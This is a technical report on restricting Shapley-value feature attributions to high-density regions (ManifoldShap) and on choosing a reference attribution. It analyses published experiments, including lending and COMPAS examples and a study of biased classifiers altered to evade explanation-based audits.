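For data with many features, Taufiq and colleagues suggest a variational autoencoder, or VAE. This is a neural network that models each data point $x$ as the noisy output of a few hidden variables $z$. The density of $x$ is an integral over all values of $z$, which is usually too hard to compute. Training therefore maximises a lower bound on its logarithm,

$$\log p_\theta(x)\ \ge\ \mathrm{ELBO}(x)=\int q(z\mid x)\,\log\frac{p_\theta(x\mid z)\,p(z)}{q(z\mid x)}\,dz,$$

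where $q(z\mid x)$ is a second network's guess at the hidden variables behind $x$. The retained region consists of the inputs with $\exp(\mathrm{ELBO}(x))\ge\varepsilon$.

Taufiq and colleagues call this region conservative because any input that passes has a model density of at least ε. The region is conservative for a fixed ε, but not if ε is a quantile of the same lower bounds. If the bound is too low by the same amount everywhere, the threshold falls by that amount too and the region does not change. But if the gap varies, inputs on which the second network is inaccurate get bounds that are too low compared with those of other inputs, and they can drop out of the region even if they are common. The VAE may also model the data poorly, and unlike a kernel estimate, its density need not approach the true density as the amount of data grows.

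### Classifiers trained on perturbed data

A user can also skip density estimation. Slack and colleagues changed randomly chosen features of each data point and trained a classifier to tell the original points from the altered ones. Taufiq and colleagues used this method for their two real datasets.

If the training set contains equally many points of each kind, an ideal classifier gives $x$ the score

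$$\frac{p(x)}{p(x)+r(x)},$$

where $r$ is the density of the altered points. The classifier thus measures how common an input is relative to the alterations. In the binary example, replacing one feature with its value from a random row makes all four pairs equally likely. The common pairs then score $0.45/0.70\approx0.64$ and the rare ones $0.05/0.30\approx0.17$, so a cut-off of 0.5 separates them.

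Half of the altered points in this example are common pairs, which are ordinary inputs labelled "altered". Even the ideal classifier is therefore right only 70% of the time, and this low accuracy doesn't mean that the region is wrong. The region depends on how the designer alters the data. Small alterations produce a tight region around the data, while large ones teach the classifier to reject only obvious anomalies. Training also determines the share of data retained, unless the user sets the cut-off from a quantile of held-out scores.

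### How much density errors matter

Taufiq and colleagues tested the effect of a bad density estimate with 50 standard normal features, with a correlation of 0.9 between each pair. The model returns $x_1$ inside a region that holds 99.9% of the data and adds $10x_2$ outside it. They trained a VAE for 10, 50 or 200 passes through the data (epochs) and computed attributions for 500 points. They also ran RJBShap, the variant by Yeh and colleagues that multiplies each model output by the density at that input. The table shows the share of points for which feature 1 correctly ranked first.

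| Density used | Mean squared error of density | ManifoldShap | RJBShap |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAE, 10 epochs | 395.1 | 79.9% | 17.5% |
| VAE, 50 epochs | 220.0 | 78.5% | 15.0% |
| VAE, 200 epochs | 63.7 | 80.2% | 10.0% |
| True density | 0 | 81.0% | 13.1% |

The errors are presumably in the logarithm of the density, since the density itself is only about $10^{-7}$ at a typical point. If so, even the best VAE was typically wrong by a factor of about 3,000. ManifoldShap's results barely changed because the region depends only on how the estimate ranks the inputs, so errors that preserve the ranking don't affect it. With 500 points, the differences in the results are small enough to be chance.

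The test is better evidence for ManifoldShap's stability than for the comparison with RJBShap. RJBShap scored poorly even with the true density, so density errors do not explain its low scores, and it scored best with the worst estimate. The experiment also altered the model only outside an estimated region. If the same VAE defined that region and the one used by ManifoldShap, the altered outputs could not have affected ManifoldShap's values, however poor the VAE was.

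### Shrinking the region in the sine-wave experiment

Taufiq and colleagues tested the effect of the region's size on data generated along a sine curve. $X_1$ is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 2, and $X_2$ equals $\sin(X_1)$ plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The model is $f=x_1$, so the interventional Shapley value of feature 2 is always zero. They computed restricted values for α of 1.0, 0.9, 0.85 and 0.80.

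At α = 1.0 the threshold is zero and the restricted values equal the interventional ones. As α fell, the values for feature 2 spread out, and at 0.80 they no longer clustered around zero. The exact values are still balanced around zero at every α, because reversing the signs of both features leaves the data distribution unchanged and reverses every attribution.

The exact region has a simple formula here, $x_1^2/4+100\,(x_2-\sin x_1)^2<-2\ln(1-\alpha)$, so the attributions for a single input can be calculated. For $x_1=\pi/6\approx0.52$ and $x_2=0.5$, they are as follows.

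| Calculation | Retained share of $\{2\}$ | Worth of $\{2\}$ | $\phi_1$ | $\phi_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted, α = 1.0 | 1 | 0 | 0.52 | 0 |
| Restricted, α = 0.9 | 0.14 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.38 |
| Restricted, α = 0.85 | 0.12 | 0.83 | 0.11 | 0.41 |
| Restricted, α = 0.80 | 0.10 | 1.02 | 0.01 | 0.51 |
| Conditional | not applicable | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.27 |

At α = 0.80, the feature that the model ignores receives almost all the credit. The sine equals 0.5 near $x_1=0.52$, 2.62 and −3.67. The larger regions include some completions near −3.67, which pull the average down. At α = 0.80, the region ends at $x_1=-3.59$, so only completions near the two positive values remain.

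Most of the accuracy loss occurs between α = 1.0 and α = 0.9, a range the experiment did not test. Taufiq and colleagues report that the restricted values are closer to the truth than the conditional ones down to α = 0.85. With exact values at this input, the conditional ones are closer. Taufiq and colleagues estimated the conditional values with a trained surrogate model, whose errors may explain some of the difference.

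### Inputs left without an explanation

The method cannot explain inputs outside the high-density region, so α = 0.9 leaves about a tenth of the data unexplained. Software needs to check that an input is inside the region before it starts, because the rejection sampling algorithm would otherwise run forever on an input outside it.

The unexplained tenth consists of the lowest-density points, so it can contain an entire minority group. Suppose that 95% of applicants belong to one group and 5% to another. Each group forms a round Gaussian cloud in two features, and the clouds are equally wide and far apart. At the same distance from its centre, the smaller group's density is one-nineteenth of the larger group's. With α = 0.99, the region leaves out about 0.5% of the larger group and 10% of the smaller one. With α = 0.9, it leaves out the entire smaller group. An auditor checking how a model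 treats a minority group could therefore find that the method explains none of the model's predictions for that group.

A lower α also slows sampling. In the sine-wave example at α = 0.9, sampling for the coalition $\{2\}$ takes about seven draws per accepted completion.

### The effect of feature scale

Changing units multiplies every density by the same number, so it does not affect the region once α is fixed. A nonlinear change of scale changes the region because it stretches some parts of the range more than others.

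Suppose that incomes have a median of 40,000 and that their logarithms are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The densest region containing 90% of people runs from about 1,500 to 145,000 when density is computed on income, and from about 7,700 to 207,000 when it is computed on the logarithm of income. An income of 180,000 is therefore outside the region on the original scale but inside it on the logarithmic scale, although both scales contain the same information.

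Interventional values do not have this problem, because each completion receives the same prediction on either scale. They can change, however, if the new representation loses information. When Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025) grouped ages into 12 ranges of equal width in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, age fell from the most important feature to the fifth for one person in US census data, even though the model was the same.

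Ranking inputs by the ratio of two densities avoids the dependence on scale, because rescaling the data multiplies both densities by the same factor. An ideal classifier trained on altered data ranks inputs this way if the alterations copy values from other rows. A real classifier may still be sensitive to scale because of how it learns.

### Choosing and reporting α

Taufiq and colleagues give no rule for choosing the best α and leave the choice of region to future work. Nobody appears to have published a general rule since. One difficulty is that the user can measure how many completions the restriction discards, but not how misleading the model's outputs for them would have been, so the two sides of the trade-off can't be compared on a common scale.

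The restriction is meant to exclude outputs that no test has checked, which suggests a starting point for choosing α. If a test set has 10,000 rows and α is 0.99, about 100 rows lie outside the region, enough to measure the model's error there. If that error is no higher than elsewhere, there is little reason to exclude the area, and α can be raised. This favors high values of α, although the threshold then depends on very few rows.

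Any single value of α is hard to defend, so a user should report attributions for several, such as 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999, alongside the interventional attributions. This shows whether the ranking of features changes with the cut-off. Taufiq and colleagues' published code includes a script for varying the region's size. The report should also include the retained shares $q(S)$ for the input, especially the lowest, because they limit how much the restriction can have changed the result. Breaking down the share of unexplained inputs by group would show whether minorities' inputs go unexplained more often.

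### Database rules instead of a threshold

Some datasets come with exact rules about which combinations of values are possible, and these rules can define the region without a density estimate. RelShap, Lee and colleagues' method, uses the same database rules they used to count impossible combinations. An input is valid if it breaks none of these rules, however rare it is. No row of the data breaks them, so small groups still get explanations. In a controlled test, 5.1% of ManifoldShap's coalitions broke a known rule, compared with none of RelShap's.

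RelShap and ManifoldShap also treat invalid completions differently. In the lender example, ManifoldShap discards donor rows whose life stage doesn't match an age of 35, which raises the worth of the coalition from 40 to 46. RelShap instead changes the donor's life stage to "middle" and keeps the income, so the worth remains 40.

This repair works only in the direction of the rule, because an age determines a life stage but the life stage "middle" fits many ages. In a two-feature illustration, Lee and colleagues fill in the age from the whole dataset when only the life stage is known, which can still produce a 63-year-old with the life stage "middle". They can add a rule that limits each life stage to a range of ages, but the ends of that range come from the lowest and highest ages in the data or from quantiles that the user picks, so the method still depends on a cut-off. Rules that hold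 for nearly all rows also need a cut-off, since the user has to set a tolerance.

Exact rules do not guarantee causal accuracy either. Lee and colleagues analyze a linear model in which feature 1 determines feature 2. Half of feature 2's interventional attribution moves to feature 1, even if the model does not use feature 1.

Rules allow rare combinations, so they cannot replace a density threshold for continuous features. The two can work together because RelShap accepts any method of filling in missing features, including ManifoldShap. The rules remove the impossible completions, and the user can then set a lower density threshold to handle only the rare ones.

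## Which attribution should count as the correct one

Measuring how much the restriction reduces accuracy requires a reference attribution that counts as correct. So far this report has used the interventional attribution, because Taufiq and colleagues define causal accuracy by it. Researchers who use a different reference reach the opposite conclusion about the same calculations.

Two groups tested interventional and conditional Shapley values on linear models with correlated Gaussian features. Janzing and colleagues found that the interventional values were accurate and the conditional ones were not. In *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, Aas, Jullum and Løland (2021) found that interventional values did worse than every conditional estimate they tried once the correlation exceeded 0.05.

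The two groups defined the true attribution differently, and neither made a mistake. Janzing and colleagues used a feature's coefficient times its distance from its mean, which is the interventional Shapley value of a linear model. Aas and colleagues used the exact conditional Shapley value. In each experiment, the method that matched the chosen definition had only estimation error, while the other method's error also included the difference between the two definitions.

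### A lender's model that ignores the postcode

Suppose a lender's model scores applicants on income alone, adding 10 points for each standard deviation. The explanation also covers postcode, recorded as the area's affluence. Both features are normally distributed, with a correlation of 0.85. If an applicant is two standard deviations below average on both features, their score is 20 points below average.

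This example is the earlier Gaussian one with the signs reversed and a new scale, so the restricted values follow from that one. The table uses a region that contains 90% of applicants. Its last column gives the error in each feature's restricted value when the attribution in that row is taken as the reference.

| Attribution | Income | Postcode | Error of the restricted values |
|---|---|---|---|
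| Restricted, α = 0.9 | −12.0 | −8.0 | |
| Interventional | −20.0 | 0 | 8.0 |
| Conditional | −11.5 | −8.5 | 0.5 |
| Causal, if postcode affects income | −11.5 | −8.5 | 0.5 |
| Causal, if income affects postcode | −20.0 | 0 | 8.0 |

The restricted values assign 40% of the 20 points to the wrong feature if interventional Shapley values count as correct, but they are almost right if conditional Shapley values do.

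Whether a change in the region improves accuracy also depends on which attribution counts as correct. If the region holds 99% of applicants instead, the restricted values are −14.4 and −5.6. The error then falls from 8.0 to 5.6 when measured against the interventional values, but rises from 0.5 to 2.9 when measured against the conditional ones.

### Inputs as causes of the output

Janzing and colleagues treat only the program's inputs as causes of its output. On this view, an input's contribution should be measured by changing that input and leaving the distribution of the others unchanged. Typing a different postcode into the program never changes the score, so the postcode must get an attribution of zero.

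Anyone who can run the program can check an attribution against this standard without knowing how income and postcode influence each other in the world.

However, interventional Shapley values can differ between models that make the same predictions on any data that could occur, such as the earlier models $x_1+c(x_1-x_2)$. *Error Analysis of Shapley Value-Based Model Explanations* (Zhao, Yu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a price recorded in two currencies. A model can put most of its weight on either currency without changing any prediction. Interventional values then give most of the credit to that currency, while conditional values credit both equally.

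The objection is weaker for the lender's model, because a correlation of 0.85 leaves enough variation in the data to show that the model depends on income.

### Predictions from partial information

Aas and colleagues ask what prediction someone should expect if they know only the coalition's features. The conditional average is the best answer in that it minimises the expected squared error. Someone who knows only this applicant's postcode should expect a score 17 points below average, because people in such areas have incomes 1.7 standard deviations below average. The interventional calculation gives the overall average, which is a poor guess.

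Frye and colleagues also worry that interventional attributions can conceal a feature's influence. In their census experiment, the interventional importance of sex was zero for a network whose decisions had barely changed.

But a feature can be informative about a score without influencing it. The conditional value of −8.5 for the postcode could mislead an applicant who wants to know what to change, as Mase and colleagues warned.

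The conditional attributions also depend on which features the explanation covers, a weakness that restricted values share. If the lender leaves the postcode out of the explanation, the conditional value for income goes from −11.5 to −20, although neither the model nor the applicant has changed. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen and colleagues also found that adding body mass index, which their mortality model did not use, to the explanation lowered the importance of the other features.

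Conditional values are also hard to estimate, as Zhao and colleagues show, although they treat these values as the correct ones. In one of their examples, the model is $10x_2$, the two features are independent, and a dataset of 100 rows contains an outlier at $(5,1)$. No other row has $x_1=5$, so averaging the predictions over rows with that value returns the outlier's own prediction of 10. The first feature then gets about 5 of the 10, although its true conditional value is zero.

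Zhao and colleagues call this kind of error observation bias, because it comes from having too few rows. Structural bias is their term for error that would remain with unlimited data. The half-point gap between the restricted and conditional values in the lender example is structural, since more data would not close it.

### Causes among real-world features

Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, apply the do-operator to the real-world features instead of to the program's inputs. Their best argument is that people explain events by their causes, including indirect ones. They imagine a model that predicts bicycle rentals from temperature and ignores the season. The interventional attributions are identical for a 13-degree day in autumn and a 13-degree day in winter, although that temperature is cool for autumn and warm for winter.

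In the lender example, the postcode has no direct effect on the score, but it has an indirect one if living in a poor area lowers people's incomes. In that case, setting the postcode before the income lowers the expected score by 17 points and setting it afterwards changes nothing, so the postcode's attribution is the average, −8.5. If income determines where people can afford to live, changing someone's postcode doesn't change their income, and the attribution is zero. It is also zero if postcode and income are correlated only because of a common cause, such as parental wealth.

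All these causal stories can produce the same data, so the user cannot determine which attribution is right from applicant records alone, however many there are. The user also needs outside knowledge about the causes, which is often unavailable or disputed.

Even when the causal order is known, there is more than one way to compute the attributions. If the postcode affects income and the calculation uses only orders in which causes are added before their effects, the postcode gets −17 and income only −3. Heskes and colleagues point out a drawback of this asymmetric version. If a model returns 1 when exactly one of two binary inputs is 1, and all four input pairs are equally common, each feature has a value of 1/4 when the output is 1. Adding a causal link of zero strength between the features changes the asymmetric values to 0 and 1/2, although neither the model nor the data has changed.

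The causal standard does not always avoid off-manifold inputs either. If income determines the postcode, fixing a poor postcode still leaves income free to take any value. But if the postcode affects income, the filled-in incomes already match the postcode. Restricting those incomes to the ellipse trims both sides of their distribution equally, so the average does not change. A lender who applied the restriction in this second case would get the causal values, −11.5 and −8.5, without losing accuracy.

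### Matching the reference to the use

Chen and colleagues argue that no single value function is right for every purpose. For loan applicants, they favour interventional values. They trained a logistic regression on data from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lending site, to predict whether a borrower would default. They then ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value and replaced up to ten of them with their means, one after another. The predicted log-odds of default fell much further when they followed the interventional ranking.

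This result was almost guaranteed, because the log-odds are linear in the features. A feature's interventional value is therefore exactly the change in log-odds that setting the feature to its mean would undo. Chen and colleagues explain the result in much the same way. Hancox-Li and Kumar (2021), in *Epistemic values in feature importance methods*, object that explaining the model in isolation from the context in which people use it makes it hard to judge the model's effects on real populations. Real applicants, for instance, can rarely change one feature without changing others.

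For scientific discovery, Chen and colleagues favour conditional values. They took gene-expression data from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. They then trained a sparse linear model, which tends to use only one gene from a correlated group. They judged each ranking by how many of the 40 genes it recovered, rather than by how well it reflected the model, and the conditional ranking recovered more than the interventional one.

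But interventional values also recovered more of the genes when Chen and colleagues switched to a model that spreads its weights over correlated genes. Fitting that model took seconds, while estimating the inputs for the conditional calculation took six hours. A researcher who wants to spread credit among correlated features can therefore change the model instead of the attribution method.

The choice also depends on access to the model. In *ExplainerPFN*, Fonseca and Stoyanovich (2026) estimate attributions for outsiders who have a dataset and the model's predictions but cannot query the model. Since predictions alone do not determine a model's Shapley values, they consider attributions that are true to the data the only coherent target in this situation.

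When the use of an explanation is known, the question of which one is correct is less ill-posed than Sarpong and Commey suggest. They call it "usually ill-posed" because it amounts to asking which axioms one prefers. In the United States, for example, a lender that denies an application must give its principal reasons. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) quotes the official interpretation of the rules, under which the reasons for a decision by a scoring system must "relate only to those factors actually scored".

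A notice that listed the two largest restricted values would include the postcode, which the model does not use. For such a notice, the interventional reference is the right one, and the 8 points are a real error. An auditor who wants to know whether scores vary with where people live has a reason to prefer the conditional reference. A city government that wants to know whether improving poor areas would raise residents' scores needs the causal reference.

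The near match with conditional values is a weak argument for the restriction, even in the auditor's case. The match holds at α = 0.9 but weakens as the region grows, so the auditor would do better to estimate conditional values directly.

### What common error measures miss

After choosing a reference, a researcher still has to decide how to measure the distance from it. A simple measure is the share of inputs for which the method ranks the right feature first. This works well when one feature should clearly dominate. But income ranks first in every row of the lender table, so the restricted values score perfectly under any of the references. The measure also treats a tiny error as a complete failure when it swaps two nearly equal features at the top of the ranking.

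Another common measure takes the absolute values of both the attributions and the reference, rescales each set to sum to one, and compares them. This helps when methods divide up different totals. JBShap attributions, for instance, include the density, so they are on a different scale from interventional ones. In the lender example, the restricted values become 0.60 and 0.40, compared with 1 and 0 for the interventional reference, so the measure detects the misplaced credit.

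The rescaled error cannot detect an error that multiplies every attribution by the same factor. If every attribution in the earlier salary example grew by a third, to match the rise in the total from 12,000 to 16,000, the rescaled error would be zero. Taking absolute values also hides errors of sign, so attributions of 10 and −10 look the same as 10 and 10. If a prediction is close to average and all its attributions are small, rescaling can turn a trivial difference into a large one.

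Deletion tests seem to avoid the need for a reference. They remove features in order of attribution and record how quickly the model's output changes. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* uses a version for classifiers based on entropy $H$, a measure of how uncertain the prediction is:

$$1-\frac1d\sum_{k=1}^{d}\frac{H(x^{(k)})-H(x^{(0)})}{H(x^{(d)})-H(x^{(0)})}.$$

Here $x^{(k)}$ is the input without its $k$ top-ranked features. A low score means that uncertainty rises soon after the first removals, which suggests that the ranking put the important features first.

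The model still needs a complete input, so the tester has to replace each removed feature with some value. Suppose the tester sets the loan applicant's income to the average and leaves the postcode two standard deviations below average. Fewer than one applicant in a thousand has a combination this unusual. The deletion score then depends on an output that the restriction is meant to exclude. Two models that agree throughout the retained region have the same restricted attributions, but their deletion scores can differ.

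Drawing the replacement income from people with the same postcode avoids this problem but changes the test. Removing income then raises the expected score by only 3 points, because the postcode still reveals most of the shortfall, whereas replacing income with the average raises the score by the full 20 points. Choosing how to replace features therefore means choosing again between interventional and conditional references. Chen and colleagues' loan experiment was itself a deletion test, which replaced the deleted features with their means.

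### Criteria that rank explanations in opposite orders

Shanklin and colleagues prove that criteria can disagree even when they use the same replacement values. Their example is a model with four binary features that returns 20 when all four equal 1. Changing one feature to 0 lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 or 1, depending on the feature. They compare three possible explanations by three criteria:

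- Infidelity is the average squared difference between each attribution and the drop in output from removing that feature.
- Sufficiency is the drop in output when only the two top-ranked features remain.
- Comprehensiveness is the drop when those two features are removed.

| Attributions of the four features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
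|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each explanation is best by one criterion. Shanklin and colleagues designed the model to produce these reversals, so the example does not show how often they occur in practice.

They also rewrite eight published criteria in a common form with three components: which altered inputs to compare with the original, which change in output counts in an explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. They conclude that the criteria test different claims about a model, and that anyone choosing between them has to justify the choice by the intended use.

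The case study is a procedure that researchers at Wells Fargo proposed for choosing the reasons in credit denial notices. It uses Shapley values to divide the difference between the applicant's score and an approved reference profile's score among the factors, then lists the factors with the largest shares. Unused factors get a share of zero, as the rules require.

The procedure can still leave out the most useful reasons. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of available credit raise the log-odds of default by 4, but only when both are present. A past delinquency adds 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley formula assigns 2 to each of the first two factors, so a notice with two reasons lists the delinquency and the inquiries. Yet correcting either the short history or the heavy credit use would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either listed factor. An attribution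 can therefore match the interventional reference exactly and still be a poor guide to what an applicant should correct.

### Which explanations people found clear

*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* compares such criteria with human judgements. Its 37 participants, five of them professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 reviews of cases from five datasets on maternal health, credit, income and fraud. For each case, they saw a risk score and, except in a control condition, a chart of the four largest attributions under one of eight definitions of Shapley values. They then decided whether the case was risky, rated their confidence and marked the explanation as clear or confusing.

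Participants found the joint-marginal variant clearest. It draws each missing feature separately from that feature's own distribution, so it ignores even the dependence among the missing features, which the ordinary interventional calculation preserves. The odds that a participant called its explanations clear were 1.52 times the average, compared with 1.18 times for ordinary interventional values and 1.23 times for conditional ones. Neither of the latter two differed significantly from the average.

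No definition reliably made decisions more accurate. But conditional explanations raised the odds of a higher confidence rating by 58% compared with no explanation, so they may lead people to trust a model more than they should.

The deletion test did not predict which explanations people found clear. The joint-marginal, interventional and conditional variants all had an average score of 0.16. An insertion test, which restores features and measures how quickly the model's certainty recovers, did no better. The variant with the best insertion score, which draws missing features only from rows with chosen model outputs, had odds of a "clear" rating that were 0.68 times the average.

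These ratings are weak evidence about correctness, since an explanation can be clear and wrong. The comparison also put conditional values at a disadvantage. For speed, the experiment used neural networks to approximate each kind of Shapley value. The approximation picked the same top feature as a slower, more precise calculation 82% of the time for the joint-marginal variant but only 63% for the conditional one, so participants may have been reacting partly to approximation errors. The audit left out ManifoldShap as too demanding for systems that must respond within milliseconds, so it provides no evidence about how people read restricted attributions.

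## What experiments have measured

Most measurements of the accuracy lost to the restriction come from Taufiq and colleagues, who use the true model's interventional Shapley values as the reference attribution. They explained known functions instead of trained models, so they knew which features each function used and could choose how it behaved where data are sparse.

### Two correlated features

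Their main test uses the earlier Gaussian example, with a correlation of 0.85 and the model $f=x_1$. They drew 500 points and computed attributions for the model's output at each one with four methods. They used a VAE to estimate the region that holds 99.9% of the data. They then altered the model outside this region, so that its output there also depended strongly on the second feature, and computed the attributions again.

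The table shows how often the second feature, which the original model ignores, received the larger attribution in absolute value.

| Method | Original model | Altered model |
|---|---|---|
| Interventional | 0% | over 50% |
| ManifoldShap | 4% | about 10% |
| RJBShap | about 20% | more than ManifoldShap |
| Conditional | over 30% | more than ManifoldShap |

The first column measures the cost of the restriction, which is 4 percentage points here. The second column measures the gain.

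On the original model, the restricted value of feature 2 is half of $v_Z(\{2\})$, and feature 1 receives the rest of $x_1$. Feature 2 therefore wrongly ranks first exactly when $x_1$ lies between 0 and $v_Z(\{2\})$. With the exact ellipse in place of an estimated region, the calculated share of such points is about 6%, close to the reported 4%. For conditional values, $0.85x_2$ replaces $v_Z(\{2\})$, and the calculated share of wrong rankings is $\arcsin(0.85)/\pi$, or 32%.

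The rankings are wrong where the prediction is close to average, so there is little credit to divide. When $x_2=1$, for example, $v_Z(\{2\})$ is 0.26, so the ranking is wrong only if $x_1$ is between 0 and 0.26. The ranking is still correct at $(2,2)$, even though the ignored feature receives 0.41.

The ignored feature should receive no credit, so the average absolute value of its attribution measures the error. This is 0.12 with the exact ellipse and 0.34 with conditional values, while the model's predictions have an average absolute value of 0.80. In this example, the restriction therefore misplaces about a third as much credit as conditioning does, a much smaller difference than in the ranking counts.

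Taufiq and colleagues ran a similar test on a classifier that checks whether $x_1$ exceeds 0.5, with a correlation of 0.9. On the original classifier, interventional values had no error, ManifoldShap had some, and conditional values ranked the feature that the classifier ignores first for roughly a quarter of the points. On the most heavily altered classifier, interventional values had the largest errors of any method. ManifoldShap's errors were mostly between −0.2 and 0.2, on a scale where the absolute attributions for each point sum to 1.

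### The altered region and the retained region

The results on altered models favour ManifoldShap because the alteration begins where the retained region ends. The paper defines both by the same region, $\mathcal{P}_\alpha$, and the notes that Taufiq and colleagues published with their code define the altered models in the same way. There is no reason to expect a model that extrapolates badly to start doing so exactly at the edge of the region the user chooses.

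The restricted values depend only on outputs inside the region, so if the two regions had been identical in practice, the alteration could not have changed those values, and the share of wrong rankings would have stayed at 4%. It rose to about 10%, which is too large an increase to be chance in a sample of 500 points. The two estimated regions most likely differed slightly, for instance because they came from separately trained VAEs. If so, a small mismatch was enough to more than double the error rate.

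The test also assumes that nobody could detect the alteration. Taufiq and colleagues report a test error of 0 for both the original and the altered model, and conclude that the two cannot be distinguished on the data. This can hold for a small test set, but not for the distribution as a whole. One point in a thousand lies outside the region, and with the exact ellipse, the squared error at such a point averages about 200. The mean squared error is then about 0.2, compared with an outcome variance of 1. A test set of 5,000 rows would contain about five of these points and would probably reveal the change.

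### How likely an alteration has to be

The figures in the table give a break-even point. Let $p$ be the probability that someone has altered the model in this way. Taking "over 50%" as 50% and "about 10%" as 10%, interventional values rank the wrong feature first with probability $0.50p$. For ManifoldShap, the probability is

$$0.04\,(1-p)+0.10\,p.$$

The two are equal when $0.44p=0.04$, or $p\approx0.09$. On these figures, the restriction produces fewer wrong rankings if the chance of such an alteration exceeds roughly 9%.

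This number does not apply to other models, and it depends first on the retained region. With exact ellipses, ManifoldShap ranks the wrong feature first for about 6% of points at α = 0.999 and about 11% at α = 0.99. Changing the model outside the larger ellipse affects neither figure. If interventional values still ranked the wrong feature first for half the points on the altered model, the break-even point would be about 11% for the larger region and 21% for the smaller one. A stronger correlation would raise the break-even point further.

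The kind of alteration also matters. This one makes the output depend on the feature that the model otherwise ignores, which is the change most likely to disrupt the ranking. If it had instead strengthened the effect of the first feature, interventional values would rarely have ranked the wrong feature first, so the restriction could have improved the ranking only slightly.

The calculation also concerns only deliberate changes. An experiment with hand-made functions cannot show how often ordinary training produces outputs as misleading as these.

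### Stronger correlations

In another experiment, Taufiq and colleagues kept the model $f=x_1$ and raised the correlation between the two features. They set the density threshold at the first percentile of held-out densities, so α was about 0.99. When the features were independent, conditional and interventional values agreed. As the correlation rose, the conditional values of the feature the model ignores spread out quickly, while its ManifoldShap values stayed closer to zero. At a correlation of 0.99, the distributions of conditional and ManifoldShap values looked very similar.

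These results appear as box plots, but using exact regions gives numbers for the same set-up. The table shows the ignored feature's average absolute attribution, which is zero in every row under the interventional calculation.

| Correlation | ManifoldShap, α = 0.99 | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.03 | 0.20 |
| 0.85 | 0.18 | 0.34 |
| 0.99 | 0.38 | 0.39 |

At a correlation of 0.5, the restriction loses very little accuracy, because the ellipse is wide and most completions fall inside it. By 0.85 the error is about half that of conditional values, and by 0.99 the restriction has almost no advantage over them. Two features that measure nearly the same thing, such as a price in two currencies, fall at the bottom of this table. The restriction is therefore least accurate for the features that give the strongest reason to use it, since the interventional calculation produces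 its least realistic completions for them.

### Hundreds of features

Taufiq and colleagues also ran tests with 100, 200 and 500 features, using the same design as their 50-feature test of density errors. Every pair of features has a correlation of 0.9, and the model depends only on the first feature inside the region and on the first two outside it.

Interventional values ranked the second feature highest for more than 90% of the 500 points, regardless of the number of features. ManifoldShap ranked the first feature highest for more than 80%. RJBShap and conditional values did so for fewer than half.

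This experiment measures only the gain from the restriction. It does not test an unaltered model, for which interventional values would have been right every time, so ManifoldShap's remaining errors could come from the restriction, sampling noise or a mismatch between regions.

The low score of the conditional values is surprising. Taufiq and colleagues attribute it to the growing number of correlated features that share the credit. But if more features share the credit, each receives less, so the first feature should be more likely to rank first.

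An exact calculation for $f=x_1$ gives the first feature a conditional value close to the difference between $x_1$ and the average of the other features. This difference has a standard deviation of about 0.32, while the largest of the other attributions is typically about 0.04 with 100 features. Exact conditional values would therefore rank the first feature first for roughly 90% of points with 100 features and about 97% with 500. The alteration hardly changes these percentages, because it affects only one data point in a thousand.

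In their high-dimensional comparison with conditional Shapley values, Taufiq and colleagues trained a surrogate model to predict the conditional averages instead of using exact values. An error of a few hundredths in the surrogate's output is enough to change the ranking, so the comparison is mostly a test of the surrogate. It is still relevant in practice, since users have to estimate conditional values too, but it is not evidence that the conditional definition itself gets worse as features are added.

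### Court records and crime statistics

Two experiments use real data. COMPAS covers 6,172 criminal defendants in Broward County, Florida, with 52 features that include criminal history and race. Communities and Crime describes communities across the United States with 128 features, including the percentage of white residents. Taufiq and colleagues call the sensitive feature "race" in both datasets.

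The classifier built for each dataset used only race on inputs inside the retained region. Outside the region, it used two made-up columns correlated with race. This follows the design that Slack and colleagues used to show how a biased model can pass an audit. Race should be the most important feature in a good explanation, since it alone determines the prediction for inputs like those in the data.

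The experiment compared explanations of the predictions for 500 held-out points from each dataset. Under interventional, conditional and RJBShap values, a made-up column ranked first more often than race did. Under ManifoldShap, race ranked first for most points and a made-up column never did.

This is a serious failure for interventional values, because an auditor would have missed a classifier that decides entirely by race. The result for conditional values is less clear-cut. They credit the made-up columns because these are correlated with race, and conditional values are supposed to credit correlated features. An auditor who knew about the correlation could still take the result as a sign that race matters.

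The paper states that the region used to alter the classifier is also the region ManifoldShap uses. The made-up columns therefore cannot affect the output on any completion that ManifoldShap keeps, so the alteration cannot succeed. An attacker who did not know the auditor's region would have to guess it, and some altered outputs could then fall inside it.

Taufiq and colleagues report that the made-up columns received a restricted value of exactly zero, which is puzzling. In COMPAS, these columns can equal 1 only if the defendant is African American. A region that excluded combinations of a 1 with any other race would give the columns credit for many African American defendants. Fixing a made-up column at 1 would leave only completions with the race "African American", which would raise the average prediction.

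A value of exactly zero therefore suggests that the region included the impossible combination, probably because the classifier that defined the region gave little weight to these two columns among more than 50. If so, ManifoldShap avoided crediting unused features in this experiment because its region was too broad, and a more accurate region would have made the explanation less accurate by the interventional standard.

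### Invalid inputs defined by a rule

A comparison that Lee and colleagues published in August 2026 removes part of this advantage by using a database rule, rather than an estimated region, to determine which inputs are invalid. They used the loan example with two features, age and life stage, and the rule that age determines life stage. The model outputs 1 if the applicant is over 50 and 0 otherwise. On inputs that break the rule, it also adds an amount that depends on the life stage, which they increased in steps. No row of the data breaks the rule, so testing the model on the data cannot reveal this addition.

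The researchers computed exact Shapley values by evaluating every coalition, and counted how many coalitions broke the rule under each method. Kernel SHAP is a common implementation of the interventional calculation.

| Method | Coalitions that break the rule |
|---|---|
| Kernel SHAP | 31.8% |
| ManifoldShap | 5.1% |
| Conditional SHAP | 4.8% |
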